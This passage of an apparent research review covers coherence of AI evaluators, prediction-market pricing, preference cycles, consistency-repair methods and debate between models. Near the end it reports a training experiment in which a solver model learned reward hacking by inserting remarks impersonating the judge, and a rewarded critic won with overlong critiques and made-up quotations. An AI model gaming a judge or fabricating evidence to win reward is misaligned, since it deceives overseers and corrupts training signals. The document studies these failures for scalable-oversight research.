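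An AI evaluator that sees the panel's current answer before giving its own could make the same mistake. It might treat an error in that answer as evidence and repeat it, and the added agreement would make the error look better supported.

### When the answer is years away

In markets on distant events, traders may also have to tie up their money for years to profit from a wrong price. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who believes that a 50-cent ticket is worth 60 cents. The expected gain is 10 cents whether the question resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the same 50 cents could earn more in the stock market. The trader may therefore leave the price alone even though he thinks it is wrong.

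The obstacle is larger for bets against unlikely events. If a ticket costs 18 cents and is worth 20, buying it earns 11%. If it costs 20 cents and is worth 18, the trader must buy the no-ticket for 80 cents and earns only 2.5%. If the trader can earn 4% elsewhere over the same period, only the first bet is worth making. Prices of unlikely events therefore tend to stay too high, and prices of likely events too low. Maresca cites Page and Clemen's (2013) study of 1,787 markets, which found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in markets with more than 100 days left.

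*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes a no-ticket that would earn about 4.2% if it paid out. That return implies a price of 96 cents, so the event appears to have a 4% chance. But traders might think the event practically impossible and still refuse to pay more, because the ticket locks up their money for most of a year. The paper attributes a substantial share of the apparent errors in long-term markets to this kind of discounting, so the price can be a poor record of what traders believe.

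Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, at rates Maresca gives as 3.25% and 4%. Too few long-term markets have ended since then to measure the effect of interest directly, so Maresca simulated 400 markets, each with ten AI traders. The traders had private evidence about an event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%. They could put their remaining cash into a safe investment or a risky one.

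| | Result in 4 days | Result in 2 years | Result in 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final price's average distance from the true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Final price's average distance from the traders' mean belief | 1.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Share of wealth in tickets at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |

With a two-year wait and no interest, the price moved further from both the truth and the traders' own beliefs. The traders had the information to correct it but preferred other investments. The loss in accuracy was only 0.7 points, compared with the roughly 6 points that Maresca's theoretical model predicted, and paying interest removed about 83% of it. Interest had a much larger effect on participation, which Maresca suggests could make long-term markets harder to manipulate.

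Interest reduces the cost of waiting, but it doesn't help traders judge whether two questions are the same, and it doesn't help with a question that never resolves. The AI traders in the simulation held back because Maresca had given them other ways to invest. A designer can avoid this without paying interest by giving agents a budget for each question that they can spend only on that question. If one budget covers many questions, agents will still tend to favour those that resolve soon, because they can reuse the money sooner.

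## Experiments on AI evaluators and their ensembles

Outside a market, trading doesn't correct an AI evaluator's contradictory answers, so designers who want coherent judgments must find and remove the contradictions another way. Several methods remove most of the contradictions they target, but only some also make the answers more accurate.

### Contradictory probabilities

Andrews and Sarkar gave language models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for probabilities about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" means more than one standard deviation. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "a small fall or a small rise". Each model answered each question in a separate session. The test covered 50 dates between August and December 2025,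 with two stocks on each date.

To find the best Dutch book against a set of answers, Andrews and Sarkar solve a linear program. It chooses bets b to make the smallest value of

Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i)

across all outcomes j as large as possible, subject to Σ|b_i| ≤ 1. Here p_i is the model's probability for event i, and b_i is the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. M_ij is 1 if event i happens under outcome j, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the trader's profit under that outcome, and the condition limits the total stake to one dollar.

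In one especially incoherent case, the model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". The first two add up to only 0.7833. Suppose a trader uses these probabilities as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. Buying a ticket on each separate event and selling one on the combination gains the trader 3.3 cents whatever the stock does, or 1.1 cents per dollar of the $3 total stake.

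GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, gave away an average of only 0.2 cents per dollar, but that is still about 40 times what rounding could explain. It was also the most coherent of the 15 models they tested, ahead of newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, gave away 20 cents per dollar. Making its 14 answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by an average of 20 percentage points.

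Contradictions increased when the questions had more logical links. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about two stocks, with more logical links in some sets than in others. Answers to the more closely linked sets gave away about 0.1 cents more per dollar. The difference was 0.2 cents when the questions were about two days instead of two stocks.

Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect, and the worst increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence roughly tenfold. The two most harmful remarks were that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70% and that the user felt really optimistic. Even a mention of the user's morning coffee made the answers significantly less coherent. A remark that pulls every answer toward 70% would increase incoherence because it accompanies the questions about both an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should sum to 100%.

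Adding useful information to the prompt could also make the answers less coherent. The answers became more coherent when the prompt stated how many of the 60 returns fell in each range, but much less coherent when the model was instructed to count them itself and start from the resulting proportions, possibly because it counted differently in different sessions. Naming the company and adding a news headline also made the answers less coherent.

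Contradictions can be larger on more varied subjects. Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on questions about politics, business and other news. For questions from forecasting sites, they asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 100%. In 58% of these pairs, o1-mini's answers were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%. When they reworded a question without changing its meaning, 56% of its pairs of answers were inconsistent by the same standard.

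### Preference cycles

An evaluator that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a preference cycle in a quarter of triples of answers on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes of the three comparisons are circular.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two OpenAI models from 2023 gave inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, when they compared three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for about 4% of instructions when the three chatbots clearly differed from one another in quality, and for 8% when they were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent for between 21% and 23% of instructions however much the chatbots differed, which is not far from the rate that coin tossing would produce.

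Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, causes many of these cycles. It affected more than 96% of the instructions that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Compared with choosing the order at random, presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Some cycles remained even where the order didn't affect GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, so position bias can't be the only cause. Asking the evaluator to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

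In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles on four criteria, including fluency and relevance. Three of the models date from 2024 and the fourth from 2025. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries were circular, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the model and the criterion.

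These figures are compatible because eight summaries form 56 triples, so a 2% rate means about one cycle per article on average. The share of articles with a cycle therefore depends heavily on how many summaries the evaluator compares. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each problem, which form 120 triples. They found cycles in 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems.

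Cycles were also unevenly spread. For one article, 17 of Mistral Small 3.1's 56 triples were circular, more than the average of 14 expected from coin tosses. Cycles appeared in the largest share of articles when the evaluators judged fluency, on which the summaries hardly differed. Both studies therefore suggest that evaluators contradict themselves most when the options are close in quality, and a cycle among nearly equal answers does little harm. Cycles matter more when a training process uses the preferences to decide which answers to reward, because the process may never settle.

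### Repeating questions and asking them together

Averaging repeated answers did little to make GPT-OSS-120B more coherent, because its answers hardly varied from one run to the next.

A different use of the word "incoherence" can make averaging look more powerful than it is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, split a model's error into two parts:

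error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers to the same question differ between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error, bias² plus variance, that comes from variance. Suppose bias² and variance are both 0.04, so error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging four independent runs reduces the variance to 0.01 and leaves the bias unchanged. The total error falls from 0.08 to 0.05, and error-incoherence falls to 20%.

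By this definition, a model that always gives an event 60% and its opposite 60% has no error-incoherence, because its answers never vary, while a model whose answers scatter widely around 50% for each has high error-incoherence. Averaging each model's answers would leave the first model's contradiction in place but remove most of the second's. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and other 2025 models, they also found that errors became more random as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Averaging may therefore help more on long tasks than it did on the stock questions.

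Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock in the same prompt almost eliminated its contradictions. The guaranteed profit fell to about the level that rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing less closely related questions made the answers less coherent. The improvement therefore seems to come from seeing how the questions are related rather than from a longer prompt alone.

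This supports the idea that contradictions survive partly because nobody sees the conflicting judgments together. Fourteen questions about one stock fit easily in one prompt, but a research agent's conclusions may depend on hundreds of judgments made weeks apart.

### Repairing comparisons

Some contradictions arise because the evaluator has to simplify its judgment. Suppose it assigns one answer a 60% chance of deserving 4 points out of 5 and a 40% chance of deserving 5, and another a 60% chance of deserving 4 and a 40% chance of deserving 3. If it reports only the most likely score, both answers get 4. When it compares them directly, it may well choose the first, which contradicts the equal scores.

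*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) keeps the information that this simplification discards. It averages the possible scores, weighted by the evaluator's probabilities, which gives 4.4 for the first answer and 3.6 for the second. It also has the evaluator score answers on a 100-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the evaluator, conflicts between scores and direct comparisons fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%.

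For direct comparisons, the usual procedure presents each pair in both orders and records a tie if the results differ. TrustJudge adds up the evaluator's probabilities of preferring each answer across the two orders. Suppose an evaluator prefers A with 90% probability when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The usual procedure records a tie, while TrustJudge gives A a total of 1.3 and B a total of 0.7, so A wins. The table shows the effect on groups of five answers, and how often the evaluator's comparisons matched human-checked reference judgments.

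| Evaluator | Groups with an inconsistency, before | After | Correct comparisons, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 8.5% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

These evaluators date from 2024. Most of their inconsistencies involved ties, such as rating A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. An evaluator could reach these verdicts because it can't detect small differences, like a coffee drinker who notices two extra lumps of sugar but not one. Fewer ties would also raise the accuracy figures somewhat, because a tie counts as a mistake whenever the reference judgment has a winner. The evaluators did become more accurate by that standard, but this doesn't show that removing circular preferences improved their judgment.

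DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an early reasoning model, was inconsistent on 64% of groups, compared with 37% for Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was built from. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. TrustJudge reduced the reasoning model's rate to 18.5%.

Hu and colleagues' method, PGED, removes every cycle from several evaluators' combined preferences by ranking the answers and deleting every preference that contradicts the ranking. It builds the ranking from both ends. An answer that beats none of the remaining answers goes in the lowest open place, and one that none of them beats goes in the highest. If there is neither, the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses goes in the highest open place. Finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard, so PGED only approximates it.

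Suppose nine evaluators prefer X to Y by 7 votes to 2, Y to Z by 6 to 3, and Z to X by 5 to 4. X has 11 wins and 7 losses, while Y and Z each have 8 wins and 10 losses, so X ranks first. Y then beats Z by 6 votes to 3. The resulting order of X, Y, Z overrules only the 5 to 4 majority for Z over X, which is the narrowest of the three.

Hu and colleagues used PGED to choose the best of ten answers that Qwen2-72B, a model from 2024, had written to each question. With three small evaluators, the chosen answers scored an average of 57.0% across five benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when the researchers combined the preferences without removing cycles. With Qwen2-72B as the only evaluator, removing cycles raised the average from 53.1% to 55.0%. Part of this gain may come from having any consistent ranking, since the same evaluator reached 53.9% with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that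 gives each answer a single strength and so can't produce a cycle.

Gupta and Kumar found no such benefit when they used a related method to rank the eight systems that had written the summaries. On one criterion, removing cycles improved Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with the human ranking by the equivalent of one pair of systems out of 28, worsened GPT-4o-mini's by the same amount, and made no difference for the other two evaluators. Each system had written 30 summaries, so most contradictions had already averaged out. Much less averaging is possible when the task is to choose one answer to one question.

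Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about chatbot rankings. They found no cycles among 20 chatbots once they averaged results over all instructions and both orders. The win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, yet it won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%. When the researchers ranked the chatbots by their results against a single opponent, only a fifth kept the same place whichever opponent was used. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 0.950 to 0.964.

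This method can repair comparisons because they overlap. Ten answers form 45 pairs, far more than a ranking needs, so a mistaken preference often conflicts with several correct ones. But if two opposite events are each given a probability of 60%, the two numbers alone don't show which is wrong.

### A forecaster that arbitrages its own answers

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that does to a model's forecasts what an arbitrageur does to prices. To answer a question, it takes these steps:

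1. It writes one or more logically related questions, such as the opposite of the original question or a rewording of it.
2. It asks the underlying model for a probability on each question separately.
3. It treats the answers as prices quoted by a logarithmic market maker, and finds the coherent prices that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit.
4. It returns the new price for the original question and discards the others.

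For two wordings of the same question, the new price is the average of the two answers in log-odds. If the model says 70% to one wording and 40% to the other, both prices move to about 55.5%. If the market maker's subsidy parameter b is $1, the trader is guaranteed a profit of about 9.5 cents.

The answers can still be inconsistent afterwards. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a rewording of it 60%, and a rewording of the rewording 70%. When a user asks the original question, the program compares it with the first rewording and returns about 55%. When a user asks the first rewording, the program compares it with the second and returns about 65%. The two questions mean the same thing, but their answers are still ten points apart. Each answer is consistent with the answer to the related question that the program wrote, but users never see that second answer.

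Running the program on its own output brings in more rewordings. After a second round, the forecast for the original question is about 60%, based on all three of the model's answers. Forecasts for neighbouring questions then share more of the same underlying answers, so random differences between the forecasts tend to shrink. But each forecast uses two from the round before, so four rounds can take 16 answers from the underlying model to produce one forecast.

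Answers to a question and its opposite are easier to make consistent. If the opposite of the opposite is the original question, the program compares the same two answers whichever question the user asks, so one round is enough. In practice, another model writes the opposites, and its opposite of the opposite may not match the original wording exactly.

Paleka and colleagues tested the program on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with up to four rounds. The model became more consistent on the types of question that the program was correcting. The gains were largest on opposites and smaller on rewordings, and correcting both together improved both. The smallest gains came from a check that compares an event's probability with its probabilities if another event does or doesn't happen. But the improvements didn't reliably carry over to types of contradiction that the program wasn't correcting,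 and the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

This is compatible with the theorem that any incoherent set of forecasts can be changed to guarantee a better average score, because the guarantee applies to the whole set and the program returns only one forecast from it. If the program lowers two 60% forecasts, for an event and its opposite, to 50% each, their total squared error falls whether or not the event happens. But if the event happens, someone who asked only about the event got a worse forecast, 50% instead of 60%.

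Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions of the program, because it is expensive to run, and used only one underlying model. Correcting many types of contradiction at once might improve accuracy more, since it is harder to pass many checks without understanding the questions. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that a forecast has improved because it no longer contradicts a related one.

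### Why coherent models are more accurate

Models that contradict themselves less tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. The differences in accuracy were small, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, and some models may have seen the stock returns during training. Coherence distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models with statistical confidence, while accuracy distinguished only 32.

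In the tests by Paleka and colleagues, how closely inconsistency tracked forecasting error depended on the type of contradiction. In one check, a model gives the probability of P, the probability of Q if P happens, and the probability of both. The first two should multiply to give the third. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from forecasting sites, and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. A second check tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Here the correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate on the news questions. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the second check but fails the first.

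Consistency and accuracy are most likely linked because both depend on how well a model understands the questions. A model that knows how two events are related will usually give more consistent probabilities for them, and the same knowledge helps it predict them. ArbitrageForecaster changes the probabilities without adding knowledge. Hu and colleagues' method does add evidence, because it weighs each preference against many others.

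The link is also too weak to identify the best evaluator reliably. Of Gupta and Kumar's four models, Llama-3.1-70B had the fewest cycles (0.8% of triples) when judging how well the summaries held together, but two others agreed more closely with the human ranking. Mistral Small 3.1 was consistent on 96% of triples, yet it ordered only 15 of 28 pairs of systems as people did, barely better than chance.

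The link makes it tempting to train models to be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal, since it can be calculated without knowing the outcome. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They propose training a second model, which would be a corrector, to look for questions on which the forecaster will contradict itself.

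Designers can also use coherence to decide how much influence each evaluator should have. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each evaluator k a noise level σ_k. The probability that it prefers answer i to answer j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

where s_i and s_j are the qualities of the two answers. If the difference in quality is 1, an evaluator with a noise level of 0.5 prefers the better answer with 88% probability, and one with a noise level of 2 does so with 62%. The method estimates the qualities and noise levels together from the evaluators' comparisons, without any human judgments, and gives noisier evaluators less influence.

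Qian and colleagues tested this on eight small models, most of them from 2024. Evaluators with fewer cycles tended to receive more weight (a correlation of 0.90 on summaries and 0.93 on dialogue). The weights were less closely correlated with how well each evaluator agreed with people (0.72 and 0.67). On summaries, the weighted panel's rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with human rankings, compared with 0.494 for an equally weighted panel and 0.504 for the best single evaluator, Gemma-2-9B. The weighted panel therefore did only about as well as its best member, but the designer didn't need human judgments to identify that member.

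This method can't distinguish an erratic evaluator from one that consistently disagrees with the others, because the comparisons of both fit the shared ranking poorly. If seven evaluators favour long answers and the eighth doesn't, the eighth is likely to lose influence even if its preferences contain no cycles. Qian and colleagues therefore warn that better agreement doesn't mean a panel has removed its members' shared biases.

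## Experiments on debate between AI models

Models in a debate can see one another's answers, unlike evaluators in a voting panel, so a model that spots another's mistake can point it out. This is true of both discussion debate and oversight debate, but only oversight debate rewards a model for exposing a mistake. Despite this difference, researchers often cite results on one as evidence against the other.

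### Discussion produces more agreement than accuracy

Models that answer better after a discussion may do so because they had more time to think. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking time. Three copies of one model first answered a question independently. In the debate condition, each copy then read the others' responses and answered again, for three rounds. In the control condition, each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. They tested three small open-weight models on 2,400 questions about facts, morals and safety, 1,700 of which had a reference answer.

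| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with solitary reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Groups that went from a 2–1 split to unanimity and chose the majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

The half-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. For all three models, discussion mostly led to the same result that a vote at the start would have given.

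The copies also became less independent. In a longer run of twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that initially disagreed became unanimous, compared with about 36% after solitary reflection. On these questions, three debating copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent evaluators, which implies an error correlation of at least 0.90. After solitary reflection, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10, which implies a correlation of 0.21 to 0.38. An overseer who sees three models agree after a long discussion therefore gets hardly more evidence than from one model's answer.

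Batra and colleagues also made models answer immediately after reading the others' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among models that changed their answer in debate, 49% to 65% had already settled on the new answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% in the control condition. The reasoning in the transcript is therefore often a justification that the model adds afterwards.

The models' answers depended on more than the number of votes. For Qwen3.5-9B, another copy's reasoning without its answer had more than twice the effect of the answer without the reasoning. Presenting another copy's unchanged response as the model's own earlier one multiplied the odds of that answer by 2.1 to 3.7. Describing the other agent as having a strong record on similar questions, rather than a poor one, multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 6.7. Calling it a professor rather than an ordinary member of the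 public had a smaller effect in every model. A designer could use such descriptions to give reliable agents more influence, but a false description would increase an agent's influence just as much.

### How discussions lose correct answers

Discussion can also leave a group less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared majority votes before and after two rounds of discussion in ten groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell in all ten groups. It fell in seven groups on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, for one Llama and two Mistrals on MMLU. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on all three tests after discussion with one Mistral-7B, a much weaker model.

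Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A group that is mostly right has more right answers that can change, which explains part of this imbalance but not why accuracy fell. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it.

Wynn and colleagues tried to give the models a reason to stand by their answers by telling each one that it would receive a payoff for every correct answer and should maximise its total. This didn't reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases they increased. However, the payoff existed only in the prompt, so the result is little evidence of what a real reward would do.

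Evaluators have the same problem when they discuss their verdicts. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested groups of three small models that used a reference answer to judge whether a student's solution was correct, then criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. None of the seven groups in the main comparison did better than its best member alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after debating, while a single copy scored 87.8%. In 35% to 40% of the cases where these copies initially disagreed, a copy with the right verdict gave in to the others' wrong arguments. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a simple verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives models little to discuss, so critiques can spread confident mistakes.

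In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) examined 100 failed discussions by hand to find out why they failed. In 65, the models reinforced a mistake they shared, so the condition that correctors must not share the error was not met. In 17, the right answer came up during the discussion but the final selection step missed it, so the correction never changed the group's judgment. In the rest, either a model with the right answer switched to the group's wrong one, or the discussion deteriorated into repetition and formatting errors. A model that switches has detected the conflict, but discussion debate gives it no incentive to defend its answer.

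These percentages describe only failures. Across all the text questions, the effect depended on which of three procedures Li and colleagues used. In the simplest, models read one another's answers and revised their own, which raised average accuracy for each of the five models tested by 1.0 to 2.9 points over a single answer. Giving each model a different method of reasoning lowered average accuracy for all five, as did making one model contradict the other. A vote among five independent answers from the same model achieved most of the simplest procedure's gain without any discussion. The simplest procedure's accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below the vote's to 1.3 points above it, a result similar to that of Batra and colleagues.

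Small differences in procedure seem to affect whether discussion helps. Wynn and colleagues found that three copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.8 points lower on MMLU after discussion than with a vote on their first answers. With the same model, test and number of copies, Li and colleagues found that their simplest procedure scored 1.2 points higher than a vote among five answers. Neither result is a reliable guide to discussion in general.

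### When discussion helps

Models can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much pairs of models could gain from their differences when looking for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. If a judge had always sided with whichever model was right, the pair would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member, depending on the models and the task.

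To get some of this gain, they compared three sets of instructions. Competitive debaters each defended one side and tried to convince a judge. Consensus-seeking debaters revised their answers toward agreement. Collaborative debaters supplied missing evidence, quoted the material exactly, looked for weaknesses in their own claims and accepted the other side's correct points. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that were real, giving more weight to the first.

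| | GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini with Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 | 42.9 |

Llama-3.1-70B scored 77.3 alone and Mistral Small scored 62.4. GPT-4o-mini therefore gained from a partner of similar ability and lost slightly with a much weaker one, although Llama-3.1-70B still gained 2.5 points with Mistral Small. The collaborative procedure skips the debate whenever the two models' first answers agree, which saves money but leaves any mistake they share uncorrected.

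Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration is at least as good as consensus-seeking, which is at least as good as competition. Competitive debaters can end up in an equilibrium where the judge learns nothing from their statements. But the ranking depends heavily on comparing the worst equilibrium of competition with the best equilibria of the other two, and on assuming that collaborating debaters want to inform the judge.

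The competitive version is a form of oversight debate, but its low scores provide little evidence about how well oversight debate would work with trained debaters. The debaters in this experiment had instructions to win but no training, and the judge was the same model as one of them.

Differences between models also helped in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where panels of AI judges read an oversight debate and then discussed it. Prompts had given about half of each panel a false belief about the topic. Discussion raised judges' accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels of seven that mixed different models. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. Outvoted judges on the Claude panels gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and adopted one 8.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% and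 27.8% on the mixed panels. The judges on mixed panels also had different personas, so the choice of models may not account for the whole improvement.

Requiring agreement did harm. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the group's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Mixing different models does not always help. Li and colleagues found that mixed groups of small models usually did better than copies of their worst member but no better than copies of their best. This is consistent with Wynn and colleagues' finding that performance fell when strong and weak models talked to each other. Diversity seems most useful when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes.

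### What a judge gains from an oversight debate

Early oversight experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts two studies from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had debaters argue about a text hidden from the judge. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that without hidden information, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly. The case without hidden information is harder for oversight, because a judge may have all the evidence about an AI agent's work and still be unable to assess it.

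Whether debate helps in that case seems to depend on what the judge does with the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of debaters and judges on code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. One debater proposed an answer and the other criticised it. In three pairings, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. The critics in those pairings were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairings, the judges checked much less once a critic took part, and debate had no effect. If a judge summarises the criticism instead of testing it, the judgment can stay wrong even when the critic has found a real mistake.

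Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A designer might therefore get nearly the same result with less computation by stopping after one critique.

People seem to gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Debate helped the human judges, but consultancy didn't. When small groups of people voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

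The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers first gave judges a false belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%, though most of Gemini's errors remained.

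Debaters can also misjudge how the debate is going. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that the two sides' stated chances of winning added up to more than 100%, and that these estimates didn't fall as the debaters exchanged arguments. Only one side can win, so their chances must average 50%, and a higher average means they are overconfident, whoever wins. People have the same bias. College debaters in a 2007 study put their chances at about 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

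If two debaters each put their own chance of winning at 65%, each can still be coherent by giving its opponent 35%, but their estimates contradict each other. In a market, a trader could sell each debater a ticket that pays $1 if that debater wins. At 65 cents a ticket, the trader would collect $1.30, pay out $1 and keep 30 cents. A debate offers nobody that profit, so nobody has that incentive to correct the estimates.

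Human judges' confidence was more informative than this. Across two of the debate experiments with people, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

### What changes when training rewards the debaters

The debaters in most of these experiments followed instructions, and winning or losing had no effect on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, used the judge's verdict as a reward to train the debaters. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned two roles. As Alice it solved mathematics problems, and as Bob it criticised Alice's solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained in the experiment. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, Alice earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

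Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. With Bob as critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a designer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

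Reward had much more influence than the prompt. Training produced the same fault-finding critic whether Bob was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against Alice. When Alice was prompted to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The failure of the payoff that Wynn and colleagues promised their models is therefore less discouraging, since the models never received it.

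But the critic, Bob, was rewarded for winning the verdict, which gave it an incentive to persuade the judge whether or not it was right. When the researchers didn't limit the length of critiques, Bob won almost every debate by writing long ones. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob made up quotations and easily swayed it. Letting Alice reply undid much of the damage.

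In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for identifying which solutions were correct, and it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. As with the judges that stopped checking, a corrector could recognise the mistake without being able to change the faulty judgment.

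A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which the DeepMind paper describes, produced more accurate solutions but also a critic that increasingly won with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems and allowed their model much less reasoning, so it is unclear which difference explains the result. Both experiments used mathematics problems with one right answer. Persuasive falsehoods may be more likely to mislead a judge when the question is whether a research plan is sound.

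### Whether debate makes judgments more coherent

Most of these experiments measure how often models are right or how often they agree. Hardly any count the contradictions in a model's answers to logically linked questions before and after a debate.

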